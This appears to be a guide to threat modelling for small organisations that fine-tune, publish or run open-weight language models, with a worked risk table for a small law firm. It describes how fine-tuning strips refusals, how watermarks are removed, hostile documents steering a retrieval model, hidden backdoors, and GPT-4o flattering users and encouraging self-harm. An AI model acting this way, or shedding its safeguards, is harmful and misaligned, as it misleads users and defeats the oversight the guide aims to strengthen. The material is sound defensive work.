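| Reporting tool (4.1) | Lets users flag harmful output | Works if users keep it and bother to report |
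| Corrected release (5.3.1) | Replaces a faulty version | Old copies stay in use |

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that malicious users can easily ignore a licence. The risk of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter someone planning fraud. Terms prohibiting misuse are still worth including, because they cost almost nothing and give the company grounds to ask a model hub to remove a version adapted for scams.

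### How long refusals last

In safety fine-tuning, the developer trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. This makes the model more likely to refuse such requests but removes little of the information it needs to answer them, so further training can make it answer them again.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that deliberate retraining has consistently undone standard safeguards within dozens of steps, each a small update of the weights. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. When OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight model in this way, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and remained as capable as before.

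Tamper-resistant training is meant to make such retraining harder. Its inventors often report that their models withstand retraining on thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attacked these models, the best defences held for only several hundred steps. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which would be a serious loss in a model that drafts contracts. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether any resistance achieved so far would seriously hinder a determined person. A small company should leave this research to others for now.

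A small developer should also assume that anyone who wants to remove the model's refusals can do so. Safety fine-tuning is still worthwhile because most customers will never modify the model, so their staff and clients will use it as released.

### Safeguards lost by accident

The company can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. If it fine-tunes someone else's model on thousands of contracts, the training may make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though nothing in the contracts is harmful.

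*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a kind of training that protects a model by scrambling its internal processing of dangerous material. The paper also cites several earlier studies in which harmless fine-tuning undid safeguards.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's list of defences includes safety regression tests, which check whether a change has made a model less safe. The legal-model company could write 200 requests that its model should refuse, such as one for a letter that impersonates a court, and give them to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. If refusals fall from 180 to 140, fine-tuning has almost certainly made the model less safe, but a fall to 174 could easily be chance.

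The test also needs perhaps 100 legitimate requests that sound similar, because a legal model that won't explain the law on fraud is not much use. Writing the requests would take a lawyer a day or two, and repeating the test would take a few hours. The company should run the test on the exact files it plans to publish, including any compressed version, since compression can also impair safeguards.

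If the results are poor, the company can add examples of refusals to its training data and test again. It should also give customers the test requests, because the released model could lose its safeguards again if a customer, such as a law firm, fine-tunes it on its own files.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model cannot easily provide information that was missing from its training data. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others.

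Their filter first checked documents against a list of technical terms. About 92% contained too few of these terms to be suspect and passed. The strictest version discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the suspect documents from the final phase of training and kept those it judged harmless, so the filter removed 5% of that phase's documents instead of 9%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

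The filtered models scored no better than chance on one of the two main tests of threat-related knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered-out subject, more than ten times what the older safeguards withstood.

The result has important limits:

- **Retrieval.** The filtered models could still answer questions when the researchers put a relevant passage in the input. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and retrieval together.
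- **Type of harm.** Filtering seems to work for precise facts found in a small share of documents. It has done much less about general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.
- **Realism.** The models were small, had no training as chatbots, and took multiple-choice tests on fairly harmless knowledge that stood in for the dangerous kind.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, but they think an attacker would find it harder to get good training data. Their research dataset and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

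OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company roughly halved several biology datasets when training its open-weight model, gpt-oss. The model did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. Halving the material on a subject may still leave enough for a model to learn from.

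None of this helps the legal-model company much. Phishing depends on writing clear, persuasive and official-sounding letters, which the company's customers also pay for, so no filter could remove one ability and keep the other. Filtering also has to happen during the original training, and a single run in the *Deep Ignorance* study took more than 2,000 times the computing power of the law firm's fine-tuning in the earlier example. For a company that adapts an existing model, the only option is to choose one whose developer filtered the data.

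That choice is hard to make from the documentation. Casper and colleagues examined ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, though the developers may have done more than they reported.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one common design, before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to select half of the vocabulary and makes the tokens in that half slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and count the favoured tokens.

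In ordinary text, about half of the tokens are favoured. If 130 of a text's 200 tokens are favoured, it almost certainly came from the watermarked model, since chance would produce a count that high less than once in 50,000 texts. Short messages are harder to judge. A 40-token phishing text with the same proportion would have 26 favoured tokens, and about one ordinary message in 25 would reach that number by chance.

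This design depends on the software that generates the text, so a user who runs the model with different software gets no watermark. Developers can instead train the pattern into the weights. Casper and colleagues report that text watermarks can become undetectable after fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model. These changes are routine, and many small organisations run compressed copies, so honest users could destroy the watermark without knowing it was there. No one has yet produced a text watermark designed to survive several such changes in a row.

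Even a durable watermark would only show which model wrote a text. A genuine letter that a law firm wrote with the model would carry the same pattern as a fraudulent one, and the pattern would not identify the sender. If the company published the detection key, a fraudster could edit a message until the pattern disappeared, but if it kept the key private, its staff would have to check texts for the police and worried recipients.

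Another kind of watermark marks the model itself, so the company can tell whether someone else's model is a modified copy of its own. This might help the company enforce its licence. Some of these watermarks last better, although training a new model to imitate the original can remove them. For a small developer, watermarking is a much lower priority than testing for lost refusals.

### Whether one more open model adds risk

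Since the company cannot control its model after release, the case for publishing depends largely on how much harm the model would add. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk, the harm from deliberate misuse that an open model adds beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible.

On this view, the legal model gives fraudsters little that they don't already have. They can download a larger general-purpose model, including one with its refusals removed, and get a convincing solicitor's letter from it. Keeping the legal model private would barely inconvenience them, but it would deprive law firms of a tool they could run without sending client files to anyone.

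Closed models are not perfectly safe either. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. It also found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and cyberattacks, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. This gap in the evidence doesn't establish that the risk is low. They expect the marginal risk to change as models and society's defences develop.

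#### The case for more caution

The main objection is that a developer cannot undo a release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, because people were downloading the larger version more than three million times a month. The legal-model company would have the same problem on a smaller scale if its model turned out to invent filing deadlines.

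The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February, found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Marginal risk also depends on what a developer uses for comparison. If each new model is 5% better at some dangerous task than the best open model before it, every developer can truthfully report a small increase. After ten releases, the total increase is 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63). Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

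#### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most thorough public example of a developer measuring marginal risk before a release. OpenAI reasoned that testing only the released version would miss capabilities that attackers could add with further training, so it trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker would have technical experts and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

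They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3). In biology, the retrained model improved a good deal but mostly stayed below o3. It was slightly ahead of the other open models on some tests and about level on others. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference, and the model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

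OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological risk, and it published the weights. Wallace and colleagues call the results noisy. They didn't retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. The comparison dates from August 2025, so a developer releasing a model now would need to repeat it against current models.

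A small company cannot afford such a study, but it can use the same reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends testing for the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify a model. A cheaper alternative is to assume that someone has removed all of the model's refusals, and then check what information it can provide, or what tasks it can do well, that existing public models cannot.

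#### The six steps for two models

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of the framework from Kapoor and colleagues. The table applies them to the legal model and to an imaginary model that a small biotechnology company has trained on hazardous data about pathogens.

| Step | Legal model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A fraudster sends fake solicitors' letters demanding payment | Someone with little training gets help in producing a dangerous pathogen |
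| Assess the risk that exists already | General models and online templates already produce such letters | Some of the knowledge is in published papers, but finding and applying it takes expertise |
| Assess existing defences | Spam filters, bank checks and a phone call to the real firm | Screening of orders for genetic material, laboratory security and safeguards on hosted models |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Lawyers rate letters from the legal model and its base model without knowing which is which | Specialists compare the model with existing public ones on tests of hazardous knowledge |
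| Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | Fairly easy, since the same checks work on a better-written letter | Very hard, since stronger controls could take years and one failure could be catastrophic |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | A small test may miss a slight rise in successful fraud | Test scores may not predict what a person could do in a laboratory |

The company can afford the evidence step for the legal model, but the results would be weak evidence. If lawyers found 60 of 100 letters from the base model convincing and 65 of 100 from the legal model, the difference could be chance. With so few letters, the gap would have to be at least about 14 percentage points to be clear. The company could still rule out a large increase in risk, which is probably enough because the threat already exists and victims have other protection.

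Weakened refusals do not change this conclusion much, since a criminal can easily find a model without any. They matter more to customers, who may rely on a safeguard that the company has accidentally removed. For example, if a housing charity uses the legal model on its public advice page, an angry tenant might ask for a threatening letter to a landlord and get one.

The conclusion is very different for the biology model. If good data is the main obstacle for an attacker, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, the biotechnology company would be paying to collect that data and giving everyone the benefit. The company could even undo another developer's filtering by training the missing knowledge back into a filtered model.

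The company would have to establish that existing open tools contain the same knowledge as its new model before claiming that its release added nothing. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* relays figures from the report of the same name on biological AI tools, which are specialised systems for tasks such as designing proteins. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. These figures don't show that the tools contain the same knowledge as the new model.

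Supporters and critics of the marginal-risk argument should therefore be able to agree on both models. Publishing the legal model is reasonable if it passes its tests. The biology company should keep its weights private and consider whether it needs the hazardous data. The two sides disagree mainly about powerful general models, which few small organisations train.

### Decisions before release

The choice of training data comes first because it limits everything else. The legal-model company might want to include real scam letters so that its model can help lawyers recognise fraud, but this would also teach the model to write such letters. The company could get most of the benefit by keeping the letters in a document store for retrieval and leaving that store out of the public release. It should also leave out any contract it has no right to make public.

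The company then has to decide whether to publish the weights. If it kept the model on its own server, it could use the access controls, logs and rate limits that Sotiropoulos lists, and correct mistakes for everyone at once. But it would have to run a secure service around the clock, and law firms would have to send it their clients' documents, so publishing this model has advantages.

There are also options in between, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* supports exploring them for advanced models. The simplest ones suit a small company best.

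| Option | What the company gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted trial for a few customers | It can see failures, change the model or cancel the release | Honest customers won't behave like fraudsters |
| Gated download, where users apply and accept terms | It knows who received the weights and can send them warnings | One recipient can share the files with everyone |
| Full release | Anyone can use, test and adapt the model | It cannot withdraw copies |

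Gating downloads does not keep a model's weights private for long if people badly want them. Meta restricted access to its first Llama model in early 2023, and within weeks people were sharing the weights publicly. A niche legal model is less tempting, but the company still should not count on gating to keep the weights secret, and should use it mainly to keep in touch with users.

Casper and colleagues describe more technical ways to allow partial access. A developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own server, tie the model to approved hardware, or release it in encrypted form. None of these is practical for a small developer. Splitting the model slows every answer, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Hardware locking needs specialised secure equipment. Current encryption methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, less than a hundredth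 the size of an 8-billion-parameter model.

A hosted trial is the best choice if the company can manage a temporary server. If a serious fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Someone would still have to notice it, so the company needs customers who agree to report bad answers, or who use invented cases and allow staff to read the logs. The company should decide in advance which results would stop the release, because cancelling will be harder once customers are waiting.

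When the company does publish, it should include a one-page test summary next to the file hashes. The summary should name the base model, give the number of requests refused before and after fine-tuning, and list known faults and anything left untested. It can report how many attacks succeeded without printing the attacks themselves. The summary would also meet much of provision 3.2 on unresolved threats, and a law firm could copy much of it into its own threat model.

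Users need an address for reporting misuse, which can be the same one the company uses for security flaws. The company can then warn registered users, replace the version on the hub, and ask the hub to remove adapted copies that break the licence. It can't trace the sender of a fraudulent letter or disable the copy of the model used to write it. Companies that host the model as a service know which models they run, so they may be able to stop an abusive customer. The developer should keep a list of these hosts, with a contact at each one.

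## A worked threat model for a twelve-person law firm

This threat model illustrates how an imaginary law firm could decide which of its risks to reduce first. The scores and hours are judgements. The firm has twelve staff, a part-time IT contractor and one office server. It runs a downloaded, unmodified open-access model with retrieval over 40,000 case files. The contractor and staff can together spend 60 hours on security controls in the first year. Drawing the diagram and agreeing the scores would take a further afternoon.

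### The system and its trust boundaries

Documents reach the firm by email and post, and a secretary saves them in the case files on the server. Each night the search software splits new files into passages and adds them to its index. A lawyer asks a question on a web page on the office network, and the model answers from the passages the search software retrieves. The server logs all of this. Lawyers use the answers in advice, letters and court documents.

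The data crosses five trust boundaries:

1. **Between the internet and the office network.** The contractor's remote connection crosses here, as do staff who work from home.
2. **Between the model hub and the server.** The firm downloads files that strangers made and could have altered.
3. **Between other people's documents and the case files.** Opponents, witnesses and clients wrote much of the text that the model reads.
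4. **Between each member of staff and the search software.** The software needs to know who is asking and which cases that person may see.
5. **Between the model's answer and the lawyer's work.** Unchecked text can become legal advice or a submission to a court.

A network diagram would normally leave out the boundary between the answer and the lawyer's work. It belongs here because false citations cross it.

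### Twelve threats and their scores

The firm gives each threat a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact, then multiplies them.

| Score | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | A nuisance |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | A day's lost work |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | Serious trouble in one case |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | Lasting harm to a client, or action by a court or regulator |
| 5 | Over 50% | Harm to many clients, or the firm cannot work |

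The scores before controls are for a system that the firm has installed but done nothing to secure. The final column shows the fall in the score divided by the hours the control takes, and the rows are sorted by that figure, highest first.

| Threat | Before | Control | Hours | After | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered model file | 2 × 4 = 8 | Compare hashes, pin the version, check the chat template | 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4.00 |
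| Stolen staff login | 4 × 5 = 20 | Second login factor for everyone, including the contractor | 6 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1.67 |
| Secrets in logs | 3 × 4 = 12 | Limit full logs to two people and delete them after 30 days | 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1.50 |
| Server open to the internet | 3 × 5 = 15 | Login in front of the server, monthly outside scan | 7 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1.43 |
| Departing employee copies the index | 2 × 5 = 10 | Let only the search software read the index, close accounts on the last day | 4 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1.25 |
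| Unpatched software | 4 × 4 = 16 | Automatic updates, monthly check | 7 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 1.14 |
| Loss without a backup | 3 × 5 = 15 | Nightly encrypted copy at another site, two test restores | 8 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1.13 |
| Hostile document | 3 × 5 = 15 | No tools, no outgoing connections, answers in plain text | 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1.00 |
| False citation relied on | 4 × 4 = 16 | Someone opens every cited case before the document leaves | 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 1.00 |
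| Overload | 2 × 2 = 4 | Limits on the number and length of requests | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1.00 |
| Retrieval across clients | 4 × 4 = 16 | Search software checks file permissions | 13 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.92 |
| Hidden backdoor | 1 × 4 = 4 | Scan the weights with a research detector | 20 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.00 |

Some of these scores rest on stronger evidence than others. A stolen login gets a 4 for likelihood because phishing is by far the most common attack in the UK breaches survey. A backdoor gets a 1 because researchers have not confirmed one outside the laboratory, although they are hard to find. The 3 for a hostile document is close to a guess, since neither scans nor honeypots measure that kind of attack.

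### False citations

A false citation needs no attacker. The model invents a case or misquotes a real one, and a lawyer relies on it.

Retrieval reduces this problem but does not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of legal research tools with retrieval at 17% to 33%. Newer tools may hallucinate less. The firm's system has another weakness because it searches old case files, not a law library. If a lawyer asks about a point that the files don't cover, the model may answer from memory. If the files do cover it, they may cite a precedent that a later court has overruled.

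Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had roughly tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), counts confirmed and suspected cases together.

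These counts include only the cases courts noticed, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents were accurate, so they don't give an error rate. They do show that paying for a specialist product is not enough to prevent fabricated citations. Charlotin lists CoCounsel and a LexisNexis assistant, both sold to lawyers, as the tools behind fabricated cases in two Californian decisions of 28 April 2026. The judges fined the lawyers $1,001 and $2,500.

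The consequences vary widely. Many people who represent themselves get only a warning. Alabama's Supreme Court ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200 in costs, barred the lawyer from making certain filings and referred the lawyer to the state bar. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports that England's Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations. He was already defending himself against a disciplinary case, so his punishment is a poor guide to the penalty for a first mistake.

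The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026 (*SRA warns solicitors over AI hallucinations and client confidentiality*, Family Law, 2026). On 17 August 2026, it published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, which applies to every firm it regulates. The SRA will take the notice into account when it enforces its rules. Large firms make these mistakes too. A judge publicly admonished Pinsent Masons after a junior solicitor used AI to draft two misleading letters (*SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*, Global Legal Post).

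The likelihood score is 4 because the firm is scoring the chance that a false citation leaves the office. Forty-two reports is a small number for a whole profession, but most such citations probably never reach the regulator. The impact score of 4 is a compromise between a judge's warning and the end of a career.

The eight hours for the control cover two hours to write the rule and a half-hour session for all twelve staff, but not the checking. If the firm sends out ten AI-assisted documents a week with five citations each, and each citation takes two minutes to open and read, the checks take 80 hours over a 48-week year. That is more than the whole security budget, although lawyers ought to read the cases they cite anyway.

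### Spending the 60 hours

The calculation for three of the rows is:

- **Tampered model file:** (8 − 4) ÷ 1 = 4.00
- **Stolen staff login:** (20 − 10) ÷ 6 = 1.67
- **Retrieval across clients:** (16 − 4) ÷ 13 = 0.92

The firm has time for the first ten controls in the table, which take 53 hours. That leaves seven hours, but permission checks in the search software take 13. Without those checks, retrieval across clients would stay at 16, the highest remaining score, and a lawyer could cause that breach just by asking an ordinary question. A firm with a duty of confidentiality shouldn't accept this risk because it is six hours short.

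A quicker control is to leave restricted cases out of the index. These are cases that some staff are not allowed to see, such as a dispute involving a colleague. Listing and excluding them would take about five hours and might cut the score only by half, from 16 to 8, because the list is bound to miss a few. At 1.60 points per hour, this control would have come third in the table if it had been considered at the start. The drawback is that lawyers working on those cases have to search the files by hand.

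The last two hours are for rehearsing the incident plan, which brings the total to 60 hours. Some of the work has to be done earlier than this order suggests. The firm has to check the model file before loading it, and should exclude the restricted cases before anyone asks the model a question.

### What the scores can hide

Likelihood and impact scores are ordinal, which means they show order but not the size of the differences. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but it may be twice as bad or a hundred times as bad. Multiplying the two scores can therefore put risks in the wrong order.

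Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the grids that many organisations use to set priorities from ratings of frequency and severity. He showed that a typical grid may correctly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and is no basis for dividing up a budget. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 faults, including arithmetic on ordinal scores, and would replace the method with fully quantitative estimates.

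In the firm's own table, for example, a hostile document scores 9 after controls and a false citation scores 8. Suppose that a likelihood of 3 means 10% a year and a likelihood of 2 means 3%, while an impact of 3 costs £20,000 and an impact of 4 costs £200,000. The expected loss from false citations is then £6,000 a year (0.03 × £200,000), three times the £2,000 from hostile documents (0.10 × £20,000), even though false citations have the lower score.

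The lowest likelihood score, 1, also covers everything from one in 150 to one in a million, so a scan that made a backdoor ten times less likely would still earn no points. Twenty hours of scanning is poor value here, mainly because of the detectors' false alarms, but not as poor as the zero in the table suggests.

Cox's most serious warning is that a grid can do worse than choosing at random when risks are either likely and mild or rare and severe. Ranking errors are possible even when likelihood and impact are unrelated, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, but a negative correlation makes them more likely. Before controls, the firm's likelihood and impact scores have a weak positive correlation of 0.24, which falls to zero without the overload row, so the warning does not obviously apply. After controls, which include excluding restricted cases, the correlation is −0.43, because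 the controls have made several severe threats rare. Twelve rough scores can't support much precision, but the firm would be unwise to rank its residual risks by these numbers.

#### Changing two scores

The likelihood of a hostile document is a guess that could easily be 2 instead of 3, and that would change which of two confidentiality controls the firm implements. The score for blocking leaks through the lawyer's browser would become (10 − 6) ÷ 6 = 0.67, which is below the score for permission checks. The other nine controls take 47 hours and permission checks take 13, so the budget would run out before the firm had blocked the browser leaks.

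Raising the impact of a false citation from 4 to 5 gives the citation rule a value of (20 − 10) ÷ 8 = 1.25. This moves the rule up the table, but the firm still chooses the same ten controls. Lowering the impact to 3 would remove the rule from the list, which no partner who had read the SRA's notice would accept.

The top seven controls stay in the top seven under all of these changes. Six of them would suit an office server that didn't run a language model, which is good evidence for starting with ordinary security. The scores for the hostile document, false citation and retrieval rows are too close to rank them reliably, so the partners should decide their order by discussing what each failure would do to a client.

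#### Overlapping controls

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues against choosing controls from the top of a ranked list when their effects are correlated. The firm's controls overlap. Blocking outgoing connections earns points only in the hostile document row, but it would also limit what a backdoor or an intruder could send out. The second login factor and the login in front of the server keep out some of the same people, so together they probably achieve less than the sum of their points suggests.

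Cox recommends choosing the best combination instead. A spreadsheet could try all 4,096 combinations of twelve controls, but it would need estimates of every overlap, and the firm has none. A rougher method is to check which other rows each control helps and favour those that help several. On that basis, blocking outgoing connections should come before most of the controls listed above it.

#### Other ways to score

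More detailed scoring methods exist, but they are not obviously better. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal et al., 2024) applies OWASP's risk rating method to language models, including open ones that small organisations fine-tune. The method averages eight factors for likelihood, such as an attacker's skill and motive, and eight for impact, each scored from 0 to 9. Twelve threats would need 192 judgements, and the firm has no evidence for most of them. Microsoft's DREAD scores threats on five factors. Critics have called it subjective, and Getir notes that Microsoft no longer recommends it.

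Krisper's fully quantitative approach requires probabilities and costs, and a small firm would have to invent most of them. The firm can still use rough money figures for the two or three close decisions, as in the example above, because people will question "£200,000" more readily than a score of "4".

### The residual-risk list

A partner signs and dates this list. It is in no particular order.

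| What could still happen | Score | Why the firm accepts it this year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tricks a member of staff into approving a false login | 2 × 5 | Stronger login devices can wait for next year's budget |
| The search reveals a restricted case that the exclusion list missed | 2 × 4 | Permission checks have first call on next year's hours |
| A hostile document distorts an answer | 3 × 3 | No filter stops this reliably, and lawyers must read opponents' documents themselves |
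| A false citation gets past a tired checker | 2 × 4 | A second check would double the work |
| An attacker uses a new flaw before the update arrives | 2 × 4 | Strangers cannot reach the server directly |
| The model contains a backdoor | 1 × 4 | No test can rule it out, and the model can only display text |
| An intruder reads up to 30 days of full logs | 2 × 3 | The firm needs the logs to investigate incidents |
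| The firm loses a day's work | 3 × 2 | More frequent backups would cost more than they saved |
| Someone with proper access copies files before leaving | 1 × 5 | Lawyers cannot work without access to their files |

The other three threats (an exposed server, a tampered model file and overload) need only a line each, because a routine check would reveal them or the harm would be small.

### Events that trigger a review

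The contractor and one partner go through the threat model again when any of these happens:

- The firm installs a different model or a new version.
- The model gains a tool, internet access or a new source of documents, such as a page where clients upload files.
- Someone proposes fine-tuning the model on case files, which would make the firm a Developer under the UK code.
- Staff start to use the system from home.
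- A serious flaw appears in the inference server, or the model's developer withdraws the model.
- The firm has an incident or a near miss.
- The SRA or a court says something new about AI.
- Twelve months pass without a review.

Near misses are the easiest of these to overlook. If a secretary finds an invented case before a letter goes out, the firm can use the near miss to check its likelihood score, but only if someone writes it down. Sotiropoulos has the small organisation's staff record risks as tickets on the board where they track their other work. A law firm could use a shared list.

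### The incident plan

Provision 6.5 of the UK code requires Developers and System Operators to write, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan. A firm this size can put both on one page. It should print the page, with telephone numbers, because staff can't open a copy on the server when the server is off.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who switches the model off? | Any member of staff, without asking. They unplug the server's network cable, leave the power on and delete nothing. |
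| Whom do they call? | The contractor, then the partner responsible for the system. Each has a named deputy. |
| How do people work meanwhile? | They use the legal databases and open case files from the latest backup on a clean computer. |
| What does the contractor do first? | Copy the logs to a separate disk, note the time, and close any account that an intruder may have used. |
| What does the firm restore? | The settings, the model's instructions, the case files and the index, from the last backup before the trouble began. The contractor checks the model's hash again. |
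| What must work before it goes back on? | A search from a junior's account finds no restricted case, a test document cannot load an outside image, and ten familiar questions get sensible answers. |
| Whom does the firm tell? | Affected clients, the insurer, and the SRA if the breach is serious. The data protection regulator hears within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. |
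| What if a false citation has gone out? | The lawyer corrects it with the court and the other side at once, and a partner decides whether to report it to the SRA. |

Letting anybody pull the cable will cause some false alarms. A false alarm means an hour or two of searching by hand, which is much less harmful than a leak that continues while a receptionist tries to find a partner.

Restoring the system needs the most thought. If a hostile document caused the trouble, restoring last night's index may bring the document back, so the contractor has to find and remove it first. If nobody knows when the trouble began, the firm needs several old backups to choose from. NCSC-IE wants organisations to define and test how to return to an earlier version of a system, and how to switch it off safely, before they put it into use. The firm does this in the two-hour rehearsal, when someone unplugs the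 cable on a quiet afternoon, the contractor restores the system, and staff check for wrong telephone numbers.

A false citation needs a different response, since there may be nothing to restore. Pinsent Masons apologised to the court and reported itself to the SRA. Family Law notes that several solicitors have reported themselves after relying on inaccurate AI output.

### How the three views would change the table

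| View | Rows it would add | Rows it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model the same threats as a large provider | Jailbreaking, model extraction, extraction of private training data, copyright claims | None |
| Short threat model and ordinary security first | None | Hidden backdoor, overload, and probably secrets in logs |
| Leave the risk with a larger supplier | The supplier stores or discloses text, another customer sees it, the supplier changes the model | Server open to the internet, tampered model file, overload, and most of unpatched software |

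Writing out the large provider's longer list would take the firm perhaps an hour and would not change how it uses the 60 hours. Most of the extra rows don't apply to a firm that uses a free model without fine-tuning it, and if any of the twelve staff jailbreak the model, their manager can deal with it.

A firm using the short version would find the hostile document, retrieval and false citation rows by asking who writes the model's input, what the model can read and who would notice a bad answer. It would skip the scoring and do the ordinary security work, which the ranking mostly supports. But it would miss the logs, and that omission would matter because they hold confidential material and take only four hours to control.

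Moving the model to a supplier would free up to 17 hours, more than enough for full permission checks. But the office computers would still need updates, and somebody would have to examine the supplier's contract and security. The SRA warns that putting client information into AI tools without contractual and technical safeguards could breach confidentiality. Family Law also reports an Upper Tribunal case, *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, in which the judges feared that entering client letters into an "open-source AI tool" could make them public and permanently waive legal privilege. The judges probably meant a public chatbot. A model on the firm's own server sends nothing to anyone else, whatever its licence. The wording could still worry a client, so the firm should be ready to explain the difference.

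### The farm advice body

The rural body's leaflets are public, so its table omits retrieval across clients and copying of the index. Overload becomes much more likely because anyone can use the page. Request limits reduce the overload score from 4 × 3 = 12 to 2 × 3 = 6, so the same two hours of work remove 3.00 points per hour instead of 1.00.

Here the threat is harmful wrong advice instead of a false citation. A score of 4 × 5 = 20 seems reasonable, since a farmer may spray before anyone can check the dose. If the page takes doses only from a table that an agronomist has approved, the score might fall to 1 × 5 = 5. That 15-point reduction would take about 12 hours of work, or 1.25 points per hour. The farmer could still choose the wrong product or misread the crop, so those mistakes go on the residual-risk list.

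The incident plan needs a fallback for the public. Sotiropoulos describes a company chatbot that switches to pre-written messages when its model fails and there is no replacement. The rural body could show the approved table and a telephone number. Warning farmers who saw a wrong dose is harder if the body follows good privacy practice and collects no names, because it can't contact them. The body could offer an optional email list for corrections, put a notice on the page, and ask local suppliers to pass on the warning.

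### The legal-model developer

A company that publishes a legal model should replace the rows about client files with four others: poisoned contributions, private text in the training data, refusals lost during fine-tuning, and a replaced release file. Any of these could affect every firm that downloads the model. The 1 to 5 scale doesn't reflect that reach, because a fault that harms one firm's clients and a fault that harms the clients of 300 firms both score 5. The company should therefore record the number of customers affected beside the score.

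The UK government accepts that some of the code's provisions for Developers apply less to open-source models, and refers Developers to Sotiropoulos's guide for details. The duty to pass on unresolved threats matters more here than for the other two organisations, so the company's residual-risk list has to be public.

New triggers for review include a contribution from a stranger, a change to the base model, and a customer's report of strange output. The incident plan can't begin with switching the model off, so the company stops accepting contributions, replaces the faulty version on the hub, and writes to registered users and hosting companies. The record should state how many of them replied, since the rest may still be running the faulty version.
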